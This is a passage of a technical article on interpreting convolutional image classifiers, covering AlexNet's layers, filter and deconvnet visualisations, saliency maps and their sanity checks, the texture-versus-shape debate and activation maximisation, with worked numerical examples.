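# Interpreting convolutional networks: visualised filters and adversarial examples

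## How a convolutional network turns pixels into labels

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that takes in a picture as an array of numbers and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores agree with the labels people gave to a large collection of photographs, so nobody has to specify what a cat or a fire engine looks like. The trained network often works very well, but the people who trained it still cannot tell from the weights what it has learned.

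Two lines of research investigate how a convolutional network turns pixels into labels. One looks for images that strongly excite a single part of the network, to show what that part responds to. The other looks for changes to an image that are too slight to matter to a person but make the network answer wrongly. Both use the gradient of some quantity inside the network with respect to the pixels.

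Much of this work started from AlexNet, the network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition. In older systems, engineers designed the image features by hand and trained only the classifier on top, whereas AlexNet learned everything in training, from the first filters onwards. The competition supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories for training. It scored entries by top-5 error, the share of test images whose true label is not among the model's five highest-scoring guesses. According to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, the best system of the older kind had an error of 26.2%. AlexNet's entry, which combined seven networks, had 15.3%, and one network alone reached about 18%. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) dates the dominance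 of convolutional networks in computer vision to roughly 2012–2020, after which transformers, a design from language processing, took over.

### One filter, worked by hand

A colour photograph reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Each grid is a channel. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights. To apply it, the network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, and adds up the products (plus a constant, the bias, which is zero in this example). Here is a 3×3 filter with two grey patches, where 10 is bright and 0 is dark:

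```
   filter          patch A          patch B
 1   0  -1       10  10   0       10  10  10
 1   0  -1       10  10   0       10  10  10
 1   0  -1       10  10   0        0   0   0
```

Patch A contains a vertical edge. Each of its rows contributes 1×10 + 0×10 − 1×0 = 10, so the three rows total 30. Patch B contains a horizontal edge. In its upper two rows the left and right pixels cancel, and the bottom row is all zeros, so the total is 0. The filter therefore detects vertical edges, but only those with the bright side on the left. Flipping patch A left to right changes the total to −30.

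After each convolution, the network applies the rectified linear function, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Patch A's 30 therefore stays 30, while its mirror image's −30 becomes 0. The output is called the activation.

The network then slides the filter across the whole image, using the same weights at every position. This operation is called convolution, and the grid of activations it produces is called a feature map. If an object in the photograph moves to the right, the activations it causes also move to the right in the feature map. A layer has many filters, and their stacked feature maps are the channels that the next layer takes as input. In a convolutional layer, a "unit" is one of these channels, produced by applying one filter at every position.

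### A photograph on its way through AlexNet

A colour photograph of a cat, 227 pixels on each side, contains 154,587 numbers, three for each pixel. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11×11 pixels in all three colours and moving four pixels at a time (the "stride"). Each filter fits into (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions along a side, so the layer produces 55×55×96 = 290,400 activations. The 2012 paper gives the image side as 224, which does not divide evenly. One possible reason, suggested in Stanford's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks*, is a border of zeros that the paper doesn't mention. According to the same notes, the layer needs 34,944 parameters because each filter uses the same weights at every position, whereas separate weights at every position would require over 105 million.

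The network then applies max pooling, which replaces each small neighbourhood of a feature map with its largest value. AlexNet pools over 3×3 neighbourhoods with a stride of two, which shrinks each map from 55×55 to 27×27. The pooled map still records that an edge was present, but less precisely where, so small shifts of the image have less effect on later layers.

Four more convolutional layers follow, with pooling after the network's second and fifth convolutional layers. The table gives the layers' sizes before pooling and doesn't show how the original network was split between two graphics processors.

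| Layer | Filters | Output | Receptive field (pixels per side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 of 11×11×3 | 55×55×96 | 11 |
| 2 | 256 of 5×5×96 | 27×27×256 | 51 |
| 3 | 384 of 3×3×256 | 13×13×384 | 99 |
| 4 | 384 of 3×3×384 | 13×13×384 | 131 |
| 5 | 256 of 3×3×384 | 13×13×256 | 163 |

The receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect a unit's activation at one position. It grows because each layer combines neighbouring outputs of the layer below. A layer with a filter of side k widens the field by k − 1 steps, and the length of each step in pixels is the product of the strides of all the layers below. The field in layer 2 is therefore 11 + 2×4 + 4×8 = 51 pixels wide, where the terms come from the first layer, the pooling and the 5×5 filter. Even in layer 5, no unit's field covers the whole image. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*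 reports that the influence of the pixels follows a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field.

The last pooling step leaves 6×6×256 = 9,216 numbers. These go into two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons each, in which every neuron has a weight for every number in the layer below. These layers are the first to combine information from opposite corners of the photograph. (A single neuron in these layers also counts as a unit.) A final layer outputs 1,000 scores, one per class, called logits.

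The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With three classes and logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck, softmax gives 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If the dog logit falls to 1, the cat probability rises to 96.5% even though the cat logit has not changed. So people who want to know what counts as evidence for "cat" usually work with the logit instead of the probability.

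Training uses one more number, the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the true label. In the first version of the example, the loss is 0.14 if the photograph shows a cat and 4.14 if it shows a truck. Training makes many passes through the photographs, changing the weights a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss.

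### Filters as pictures

The simplest way to see what training has produced is to print the first-layer filters as small images. The image of the worked filter, for example, also shows, up to scale, the patch that produces the largest response among patches of equal norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values). The norm must be fixed because doubling every pixel doubles the response. Before the ReLU, the response is a dot product, which equals the norm of the filter times the norm of the patch times the cosine of the angle between the two as lists of numbers. With both norms fixed, only the cosine can vary, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when the patch is a positive multiple of the filter.

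Patches A and B both have a norm of √600. The filter multiplied by ten, with columns 10, 0 and −10, has the same norm but gives a response of 60, twice that of patch A. (Networks commonly subtract an average from the pixels first, so a negative value means darker than average.) A greyscale image of the filter therefore shows the patch it responds to most strongly, among patches of equal norm. A first-layer filter in AlexNet has three slices, for red, green and blue, so it can be printed as a colour image. These images do not show every patch that excites a unit. Patch A, for example, points 60 degrees away from the ideal patch and still gets half the response.

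AlexNet's 96 filters are edges and stripes at various angles and widths, and blobs of opposing colours. Such filters are typical. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) write in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* that the first layer of every vision model they had examined consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which are patterns of stripes that fade out towards the sides. The filters in InceptionV1, a 2014 Google network, are messier, and the researchers suspect this is because its training signal reached the early layers poorly. They noticed that Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs, one the negative of the other. The worked example suggests this is because the ReLU sets the −30 from the mirrored edge to zero, so detecting that edge takes a second filter with reversed signs.

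The training images also affect what the first layer learns. An experiment in Dive into Deep Learning trained a network of the same design on small greyscale pictures of clothing, enlarged eightfold. The changes to its first-layer weights look like broad bars and smooth shading, and they lack colour and fine edges, as do the pictures.

Neuroscientists had found oriented edge detectors long before, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the cat's visual cortex. Some cells fired for a bar of light at one angle and hardly at all for bars at other angles. Fu (2023) notes in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* that showing spots and bars remains a common way to locate a cell's receptive field. This method works for the early visual areas.

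Printing the filters of deeper layers is much less informative. A second-layer filter has 96 slices of 5×5 weights, and each slice applies to one feature map of the first layer. A large weight in the corner of slice 17 means that first-layer unit 17's activity in that corner strongly affects the filter's output, which is unhelpful unless the reader knows what unit 17 responds to. Krishna (2025), in *Interpretability*, a lecture at the University of Washington, prints three layers of filters from a small network and calls the higher ones "not that interesting". Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, found that the many input channels can be reduced to three and printed in colour. The pictures have a neat spatial structure, but they reveal little about what the weights do in the network without an account of the input channels.

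Multiplying the layers' weights together to get back to pixels can give badly wrong results, because it ignores the ReLUs in between. Olah and colleagues describe second-layer units in InceptionV1 that detect an edge whichever side is dark, by adding the outputs of a Gabor filter and its negative. Such a unit built from the worked filter gives 30 for both patch A and its mirror image. But adding the two filters' weights gives zero at every entry, which would suggest that the unit responds to nothing. No single picture made of weights can represent a unit like this. Voss and colleagues report the same kind of cancellation for units that detect object boundaries.

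### The input gradient

Training already uses a method that gets around the problem. Lowering the loss requires calculating how it would change if each weight rose slightly. Backpropagation does this by starting at the output and working back through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. It can also continue back to the pixels. With the weights held fixed, it can calculate how any number in the network (an activation, a logit or the loss) would change as each pixel changes. These rates of change form the input gradient. For the cat photograph, the gradient has 154,587 entries, one for each pixel in each colour, and a single backward pass computes them all.

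On patch A, raising a pixel in the left column by 1 increases the worked filter's activation from 30 to 31, raising one in the right column by 1 reduces it to 29, and changing one in the middle column has no effect. The gradient is therefore 1, 0, −1 in every row, which is the filter itself. On the mirrored patch, the sum is −30 and the activation is 0. A small change to any pixel leaves the activation at 0, so the gradient is zero everywhere.

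Deeper units work the same way, except that the gradient passes only through the ReLUs that are active on a given image and, in max pooling, only to the largest input. Near that image, a deep unit behaves much like a single filter over the pixels, and the input gradient is that filter. Other images activate different ReLUs, so the gradient differs. The gradient therefore gives a direction only for a small step and must be recomputed after each step.

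Two uses of this loop recur in research on interpreting these networks. Feature visualisation starts from a blank or random image and follows the gradient that raises a unit's activation. Starting instead from a photograph, such as one of a cat, and following the gradient that raises the loss or the logit of a wrong class can produce an adversarial example, an image that still looks like a cat to a person but that the network labels as something else. Krishna's lecture lists nearly the same steps for both procedures. They differ mostly in their constraints, since a feature visualisation usually needs some pressure towards looking like a natural image, while an adversarial example has to stay close to the original photograph.

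### Measuring a small change

"Close" is commonly defined using one of two norms. If an image has just two pixels, and the first changes by +3 and the second by −4, the L2 norm of the change is its ordinary length, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, which is 4 here. An attacker's perturbation budget, ε, caps one of these norms. According to lecture notes from MIT, an L∞ budget keeps every pixel within ε of its original value, while an L2 budget keeps the whole image within a distance ε of the original. With ε = 4, the change above is allowed under L∞ but not under L2.

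In a full-sized image, the two norms can differ greatly. Changing each of the cat photograph's 154,587 values by 1, on a scale of 0 to 255, gives an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 393. Changing a single value by 100 gives 100 for both. The faint change to the whole image is therefore smaller by L∞ but larger by L2, so a value of ε means little unless the norm is specified. Neither norm is a good measure of what people notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a viewer, but it can change pixel values greatly along sharp edges, which makes the perturbation large by both norms.

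## Tracing activations back to pixels: the deconvnet study of 2013

Printed filters reveal little about units beyond the first layer. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) instead took a photograph that strongly excites a deep unit and traced the activation back through the layers to the pixels. Their tool, called a deconvolutional network or deconvnet, reuses the filters of the network under study and has no weights of its own. They applied it to a close relative of AlexNet, which they had trained on ImageNet for 12 days on a single graphics card.

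### Running the layers backwards

The photograph first goes through the network in the normal way. The researcher then picks one activation, such as that of a layer 5 unit at one position, and sets all the others in that layer to zero. The deconvnet works back to the pixels layer by layer, unpooling (where the layer has pooling), rectifying and filtering at each one.

Unpooling can only approximately reverse max pooling, which keeps just the largest value in each neighbourhood. During the forward pass, the deconvnet records the position of each maximum in what Zeiler and Fergus call switches. Suppose a 2×2 neighbourhood contains 1 and 7 in its top row and 3 and 2 in its bottom row. Pooling passes on the 7, and the switch records "top right". If a signal of 5 later returns to this neighbourhood, the deconvnet puts the 5 at the top right and zeros in the other three places.

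Rectifying means applying a ReLU to the returning signal. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that a reconstruction of them shouldn't be negative either.

In the forward direction, a filter turns a patch into one number. Transposed filtering multiplies the whole filter by that number and places the resulting patch where the original was. Where patches overlap, their values add up. The vertical-edge filter from the previous section gave an activation of 30 on patch A, so transposed filtering produces a patch with 30 in the left column, 0 in the middle and −30 on the right.

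The result is the filter multiplied by 30, not patch A, whose columns were 10, 10 and 0. Any other patch that excited the unit would have given the same picture at a different strength, so for first-layer units the deconvnet only reproduces the filter. In deeper layers the pictures vary from photograph to photograph because the switches vary. The deconvnet uses nothing else from the photograph except the starting activation.

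### Three ways back through a ReLU

At about the same time, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman at Oxford used the input gradient for a similar purpose. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), they calculated the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the pixels of a photograph. For each pixel, they kept the largest absolute value among the three colours and displayed the results as an image, called a saliency map. Bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the logit most.

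These pixels should lie on the object, so Simonyan and his co-authors used the maps to draw boxes around objects and entered the boxes in ImageNet's 2013 localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had learned from labels alone, without the objects' locations.

Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvnet does almost the same calculation as backpropagation. Both send the signal back through a convolutional layer by transposed filtering, and through max pooling by routing it to the position of the maximum, which the deconvnet's switches record. They differ at the ReLU, where backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass. The deconvnet instead blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative.

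A year later, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules in a method they called guided backpropagation. The table shows how each method handles a returning signal of (−4, 5, 6) at three ReLUs whose forward inputs were (2, −1, 3).

| Method | Where the signal passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (saliency maps) | Forward input is positive | (−4, 0, 6) |
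| Deconvnet | Returning signal is positive | (0, 5, 6) |
| Guided backpropagation | Both are positive | (0, 0, 6) |

Only backpropagation gives a true gradient. Its −4 means that raising this activation would lower the activation or logit under study, and the other two methods discard this information. The deconvnet also passes the 5 back, although the ReLU there was off, so a small change to its input would have made no difference.

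Springenberg and his co-authors needed a new method, guided backpropagation, because their network had no max pooling and therefore no switches. The deconvnet did not produce recognisable pictures for the network's higher layers, while guided backpropagation produced sharp ones. They then added max pooling to the trained network to obtain switches, and guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without them.

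### What excites units in each layer

Zeiler and Fergus picked random units in layers 2 to 5 and found the nine validation images, out of 50,000, that activated each unit most. They printed the nine deconvnet pictures next to the corresponding image patches. Layer 2 units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Some layer 3 units responded to textures such as mesh, and others to printed text. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with units for dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 units responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in a variety of poses.

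The patches for one layer 5 unit had different objects in the foreground and seemed to have nothing in common. The deconvnet pictures showed the grass behind those objects, which is easy to miss when looking only at the patches.

Nine images out of 50,000 are extreme cases, though, and a unit may respond moderately to many other things. Researchers later tested how well such images help people predict a unit's behaviour. Zeiler and Fergus also studied the layers without relying on the pictures. When they shifted a photograph slightly, layer 1's activations changed a lot and layer 7's much less. They also trained simple linear classifiers on each layer's activations to recognise the objects in another collection of photographs, Caltech-101. Accuracy was 44.8% with layer 1 and 86.2% with layer 5. Later layers therefore contain information about object categories in a more usable form, whatever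 visual patterns they get it from.

### Covering parts of a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether the network identifies an object from the object itself or from its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. One photograph showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible.

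They used the same test to check the deconvnet. For each position of the square, they measured the activation of the layer 5 unit that had responded most strongly to the full photograph. The activation fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the deconvnet picture. This is useful evidence because the test uses neither switches nor a backward pass.

The unit with the strongest response doesn't always respond to the part of the image that matters most for the label. In a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to the lettering, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest unit responded to faces, but the probability of the correct class depended on a dog.

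In a smaller experiment, Zeiler and Fergus looked for evidence that the network matches the same part of different animals. They masked an eye, the nose or a random area in five photographs of dogs and measured how consistently the activations changed from dog to dog. On their scale, where lower is more consistent, layer 5 scored between 0.067 and 0.079 for the eyes and nose and 0.107 for random areas. In layer 7 the gap almost disappeared. These results are consistent with the idea that layer 5 represents parts, but five photographs is a very small sample.

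### The redesign

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve AlexNet. Its first-layer filters were a mixture of very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between. The deconvnet pictures of layer 2 showed aliasing, the false patterns that come from sampling an image too coarsely, as when a striped shirt shimmers on television. They attributed this to the first layer's stride of four pixels. They reduced the stride to two and the filters from 11×11 to 7×7. The new pictures were cleaner, and top-5 validation error for a single network fell from 18.1%, in their own replication of AlexNet, to 16.5%.

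The pictures seem to have revealed a real fault, but this is only weak evidence for the deconvnet. Anyone can print first-layer filters without one, so only the aliasing in layer 2 required it. Zeiler and Fergus also connected some middle layers fully, which AlexNet's split between two processors had left only partly connected. They don't report a run that separates this change from the new filters and stride. Halving the stride also lets the first layer apply its filters at about four times as many positions, which might reduce the error even if the old pictures had looked fine. Widening layers 3 to 5 of the redesigned network brought the error down further, to 16.0%, though no picture had suggested this change. None of these error rates is evidence that the pictures of the deeper layers are accurate.

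### Do the pictures depend on what the network has learned?

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argued in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation produce clean pictures because they partly copy the photograph. They first considered a small convolutional network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They showed that if the network has enough filters, guided backpropagation from any of its logits approximately returns the input image.

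This can be explained one patch of the photograph at a time. The forward ReLU lets through only the filters that respond positively to the patch, which are those at an angle of less than 90 degrees to it. Random filters point in all directions, but the average of those within 90 degrees of the patch points in the same direction as the patch. Backpropagation multiplies each of these filters by a weight from the layer above, and since these weights are negative as often as positive, the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation discards the filters with negative weights, and the sum of the rest looks like the patch. The same happens at every patch, so the whole photograph reappears, whichever class the researcher chose.

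The copying works best when patches are small, because a random filter is then more likely to resemble a patch. In one experiment, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a better copy than a fully connected network with 70,000 neurons.

The deconvnet ignores the forward ReLU, so it produced only noise in the small random network, which had no pooling. When Nie and his co-authors added max pooling, the photograph became recognisable. The largest value in a neighbourhood usually comes from a place where the filter responded positively, so the switches select nearly the same positions as the forward ReLU.

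In trained networks the copying is only partial, because the learned filters remove parts of the photograph. In VGG-16, a 16-layer network from Oxford, the class had very little effect on which parts they removed. Nie and colleagues compared the pictures for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images, and the saliency maps differed far more than the deconvnet or guided backpropagation pictures did. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed considerably, but the other two pictures hardly changed.

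Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a general test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and compared the pictures before and after. If a picture explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Gradient pictures passed this test, but those from guided backpropagation stayed the same. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Gradients again changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to those from guided backpropagation.

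Adebayo and colleagues did not test the deconvnet itself. It would probably have done badly on the first test, because Nie and colleagues got recognisable deconvnet pictures from a VGG-16 with random weights.

Later work partly supports this verdict. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradient unmodified are sensitive to random weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. Its experiments used images containing several objects, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted the object that determined the label, and its pictures for the trained networks looked different from those for a random network. In a photograph with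 one main object, by contrast, a copy of the outline looks like a good explanation for almost any network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the test, applying it to a new type of image classifier.

Despite these objections, the 2013 pictures are probably a fair guide to where in a patch an activation comes from. The objections mostly concern pictures traced from class logits, whereas Zeiler and Fergus traced units in convolutional layers. Their pictures also left out the objects in front of the grass, which a plain copy of the photograph would have included, and the occlusion test confirmed without a deconvnet that the pictured regions matter to the units. The sharp detail in the pictures is less trustworthy, since much of it may come from the photograph through the switches and have no effect on the unit.

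### Edges, then textures, then parts, then objects?

The top-nine displays fit a popular account of convolutional networks, in which successive layers combine edges into textures, textures into parts, and parts into objects. But edge detectors do not always appear in the first layer. In Springenberg's network without pooling, Gabor filters appeared only in the third.

More importantly, a display of dog faces doesn't show what about them excites the unit. It could be the arrangement of eyes and nose, or the fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, list the deconvnet pictures among the evidence that networks recognise objects by shape, then describe an experiment that suggests they rely more on texture.

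They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Four standard networks had classified all the source images correctly. People and networks then sorted the results into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), 22.1% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, and 17.2% for VGG-16. AlexNet, the closest of these to the network in the deconvnet study, relied on shape the most of the four networks but still chose the texture more often.

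The cause seems to lie mainly in the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained ResNet-50 on these images, its share of shape answers rose to 81%. Ordinary ImageNet photographs don't force a network to learn shapes. A modified ResNet-50 whose units each covered at most 9×9 pixels still had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on them. The same design reached only 10.0% on the repainted images.

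Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to how Geirhos and his co-authors made and presented these images. Style transfer carries over colours and bits of contour along with the texture. It also fills the background with the texture, so the texture class covers more of the image than the shape class. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

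In their own experiment, they removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured the remaining accuracy. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6×6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

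| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP (a transformer trained with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost most of its accuracy when the shuffling broke up local shapes, but only about a fifth of it when the filter reduced texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Better training greatly reduces this reliance. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

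The two experiments can give opposite results for the same network because the conflict test measures which cue determines the answer when the two disagree, while the suppression test measures whether the network still answers correctly without one of them. Suppose texture adds 3 to the logit of the class it suggests, shape adds 2, and all other logits are 0. This network always classifies a cat with elephant skin as "elephant", so the conflict test would find a complete bias towards texture. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both cues support "cat". If a researcher removes the texture, shape still adds 2 and the network still answers "cat", so the suppression test would find no reliance on texture.

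The suppression test also removes more of one cue than the other. By Burgert's own measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A network might therefore lose less accuracy when texture is suppressed because more of the texture remains. The two studies also define texture differently. Geirhos and his co-authors count many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, so some of what Burgert and his co-authors call local shape would count as texture in the earlier experiment.

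Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raise another problem with the conflict test. Its score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that identifies 80% and 20%. This matters because networks often recognise neither cue in these images. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 labels, the networks identified only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures. People also disagreed about many of the textures.

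Kim and colleagues then made clearer images, each with a single cue, from ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture. They scored the networks by how high the correct label ranked among all 1,000. A texture preference of 0.5 means a network handles both cues equally well. ResNet-50 scored 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The new figure is also skewed, because they chose the classes to make both cues easy to recognise, which pushes the score towards 0.5.

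How much these networks use texture is therefore still unsettled, partly because researchers define texture differently. But the conflict and suppression tests both indicate that standard ImageNet training doesn't make a network depend heavily on an object's overall shape. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3×3 shuffle, which leaves many parts intact but moves them out of place. So a layer 5 unit that responds to dogs in many poses may be detecting fur, eyes and noses in roughly the same area, without representing how a dog's parts are arranged.

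## Synthesising images that activate a unit

A photograph that excites a unit does not by itself show what the unit responds to. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the example of a photograph of a bird on a branch, where the unit could be responding to the bird or the branch.

Activation maximisation, which produces the feature visualisations described earlier, is meant to avoid this problem by building an image from scratch, so whatever appears in the image should be there because it raises the activation. In practice the image also depends on the constraints that make it legible, and most research since 2009 has been about those constraints.

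### Activation minus a penalty

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced this method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They searched for the image of a fixed norm that most strongly activates a given unit. Starting from random pixels, they repeatedly took a step along the gradient of the unit's activation and rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images, until the activation stopped rising.

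Later researchers mostly replaced the fixed norm with a penalty. If x is the image, a(x) the activation and R(x) the penalty, the method looks for the image with the largest value of

```
a(x) − R(x)
```

and each step changes the image to

```
x + η × (gradient of a − gradient of R)
```

where η is the step size.

A linear unit with two input pixels illustrates gradient ascent with a penalty. Suppose its weights are w = (3, 4), so the activation is 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the penalty is λ(x₁² + x₂²). The gradient of the activation is always (3, 4), so without a penalty the image would grow without limit. The gradient of the penalty is (2λx₁, 2λx₂), and the two balance at x = w/(2λ). With λ = 0.5, the best image is (3, 4), a copy of the filter. With λ = 1, it is (1.5, 2), the same pattern at half the contrast. Starting from zeros with λ = 0.5 and step size η = 0.5, the ascent goes through (1.5, 2),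 (2.25, 3) and (2.625, 3.5), halving the remaining distance at each step.

A deep unit has no such formula, because the gradient changes with the image, and ascents from different starting points may reach different peaks. Erhan and colleagues therefore tried nine random starts per unit. They were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same picture, and each picture mostly excited its own unit more than the other units. But their networks were small and had learned, without labels, from handwritten digits and from 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs.

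Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They started from an image of zeros, maximised a class's logit minus λ‖x‖², and then added the average training image. The resulting images show recognisable aspects of the class, often several at once. Maximising the class probability instead gave less clear images, which they attributed to the probability's dependence on the other classes' logits.

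Nguyen and colleagues suggest another reason. The gradient of a class's probability contains the probability as a factor. At the start, when 1,000 classes are about equally likely, that factor is about 0.001, so the image hardly changes. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes the factor but still takes the other classes into account. This can be useful when classes look alike, as the hartebeest and the impala do. An image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" strongly as well, and may not show what separates the two antelopes.

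### Why the images fill with noise

On a deep network, gradient ascent without further constraints usually produces fine-grained noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that maximises the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network labels it "bell pepper", but a person sees no pepper in it. Penalising the image's norm doesn't solve this, because it treats coarse and fine patterns alike. For example, the pixel rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both have a norm of 2.

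In the Distill article *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) trace part of the noise to strides and pooling. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row. Every second pixel lies under two positions of the filter, and the pixels between them lie under only one. If all the weights are 1 and every position matters equally, the gradient along the row is 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, whatever the image shows. Each optimisation step adds this pattern to the image again, and several such layers compound it.

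They write that they do not fully understand the noise but think it is closely related to adversarial examples. The training data may be another cause. Photographs contain very little of this fine alternating pattern, so training does little to stop the network from responding to it.

### Smoothing and jitter

One remedy is to favour images in which neighbouring pixels are similar, as they usually are in natural images. A total variation penalty does this by penalising differences between neighbours, and blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several constraints to produce more recognisable images.

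Smoothing also removes real detail. In the two-pixel example with λ = 0.5, adding the penalty (x₁ − x₂)² moves the best image from (3, 4) to (3.4, 3.6). For a unit with weights (4, 3), the best image becomes (3.6, 3.4). The two units give more weight to different pixels, but their images are now almost the same. The penalty shrinks any difference between the two pixels to a fifth of its size, including the contrast across an edge. Some researchers therefore use an edge-preserving filter instead of a plain blur.

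Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, assuming that a unit still responds to the feature it detects after a small change. The checkerboard in the gradient is fixed to the network's grid, so moving the image by one pixel reverses the pattern relative to the image. Over many steps these contributions largely cancel, while broad shapes keep getting stronger.

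Smoothing and jitter affect only small neighbourhoods, so an image for "bell pepper" often has pieces of pepper scattered across it. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network ever learned what a whole pepper looks like. Such images can't answer this question, because adding another patch of shiny green skin easily raises the activation, even in a network that also represents the whole pepper.

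### Waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, from gradual changes in brightness across the whole picture to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. In photographs, a wave's usual strength is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimised the image's Fourier coefficients, which specify the waves, and scaled each one by the usual strength at its frequency.

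Suppose one wave is ten times finer than another, so its usual strength is a tenth as great. Changing its scaled coefficient by 1 changes the image only a tenth as much. The gradient for that coefficient is also a tenth as large, so a step of plain gradient ascent changes the coefficient a tenth as much. One step therefore changes the fine wave in the image a hundredth as much as the coarse one. The method treats colour similarly, using the correlations between red, green and blue in the training photographs.

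This method changes which peak the ascent reaches and how soon, without ruling out any image or moving any peak. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method counts as a constraint, although it reduces the noise even when all the other constraints are off. Measuring distance differently can also make the noise worse, as with the L∞ norm, under which the steepest step changes every pixel by the same amount.

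The article's standard procedure combines the Fourier method with random movement. Each image takes 2,560 steps. Each step shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

### Pictures of InceptionV1's units

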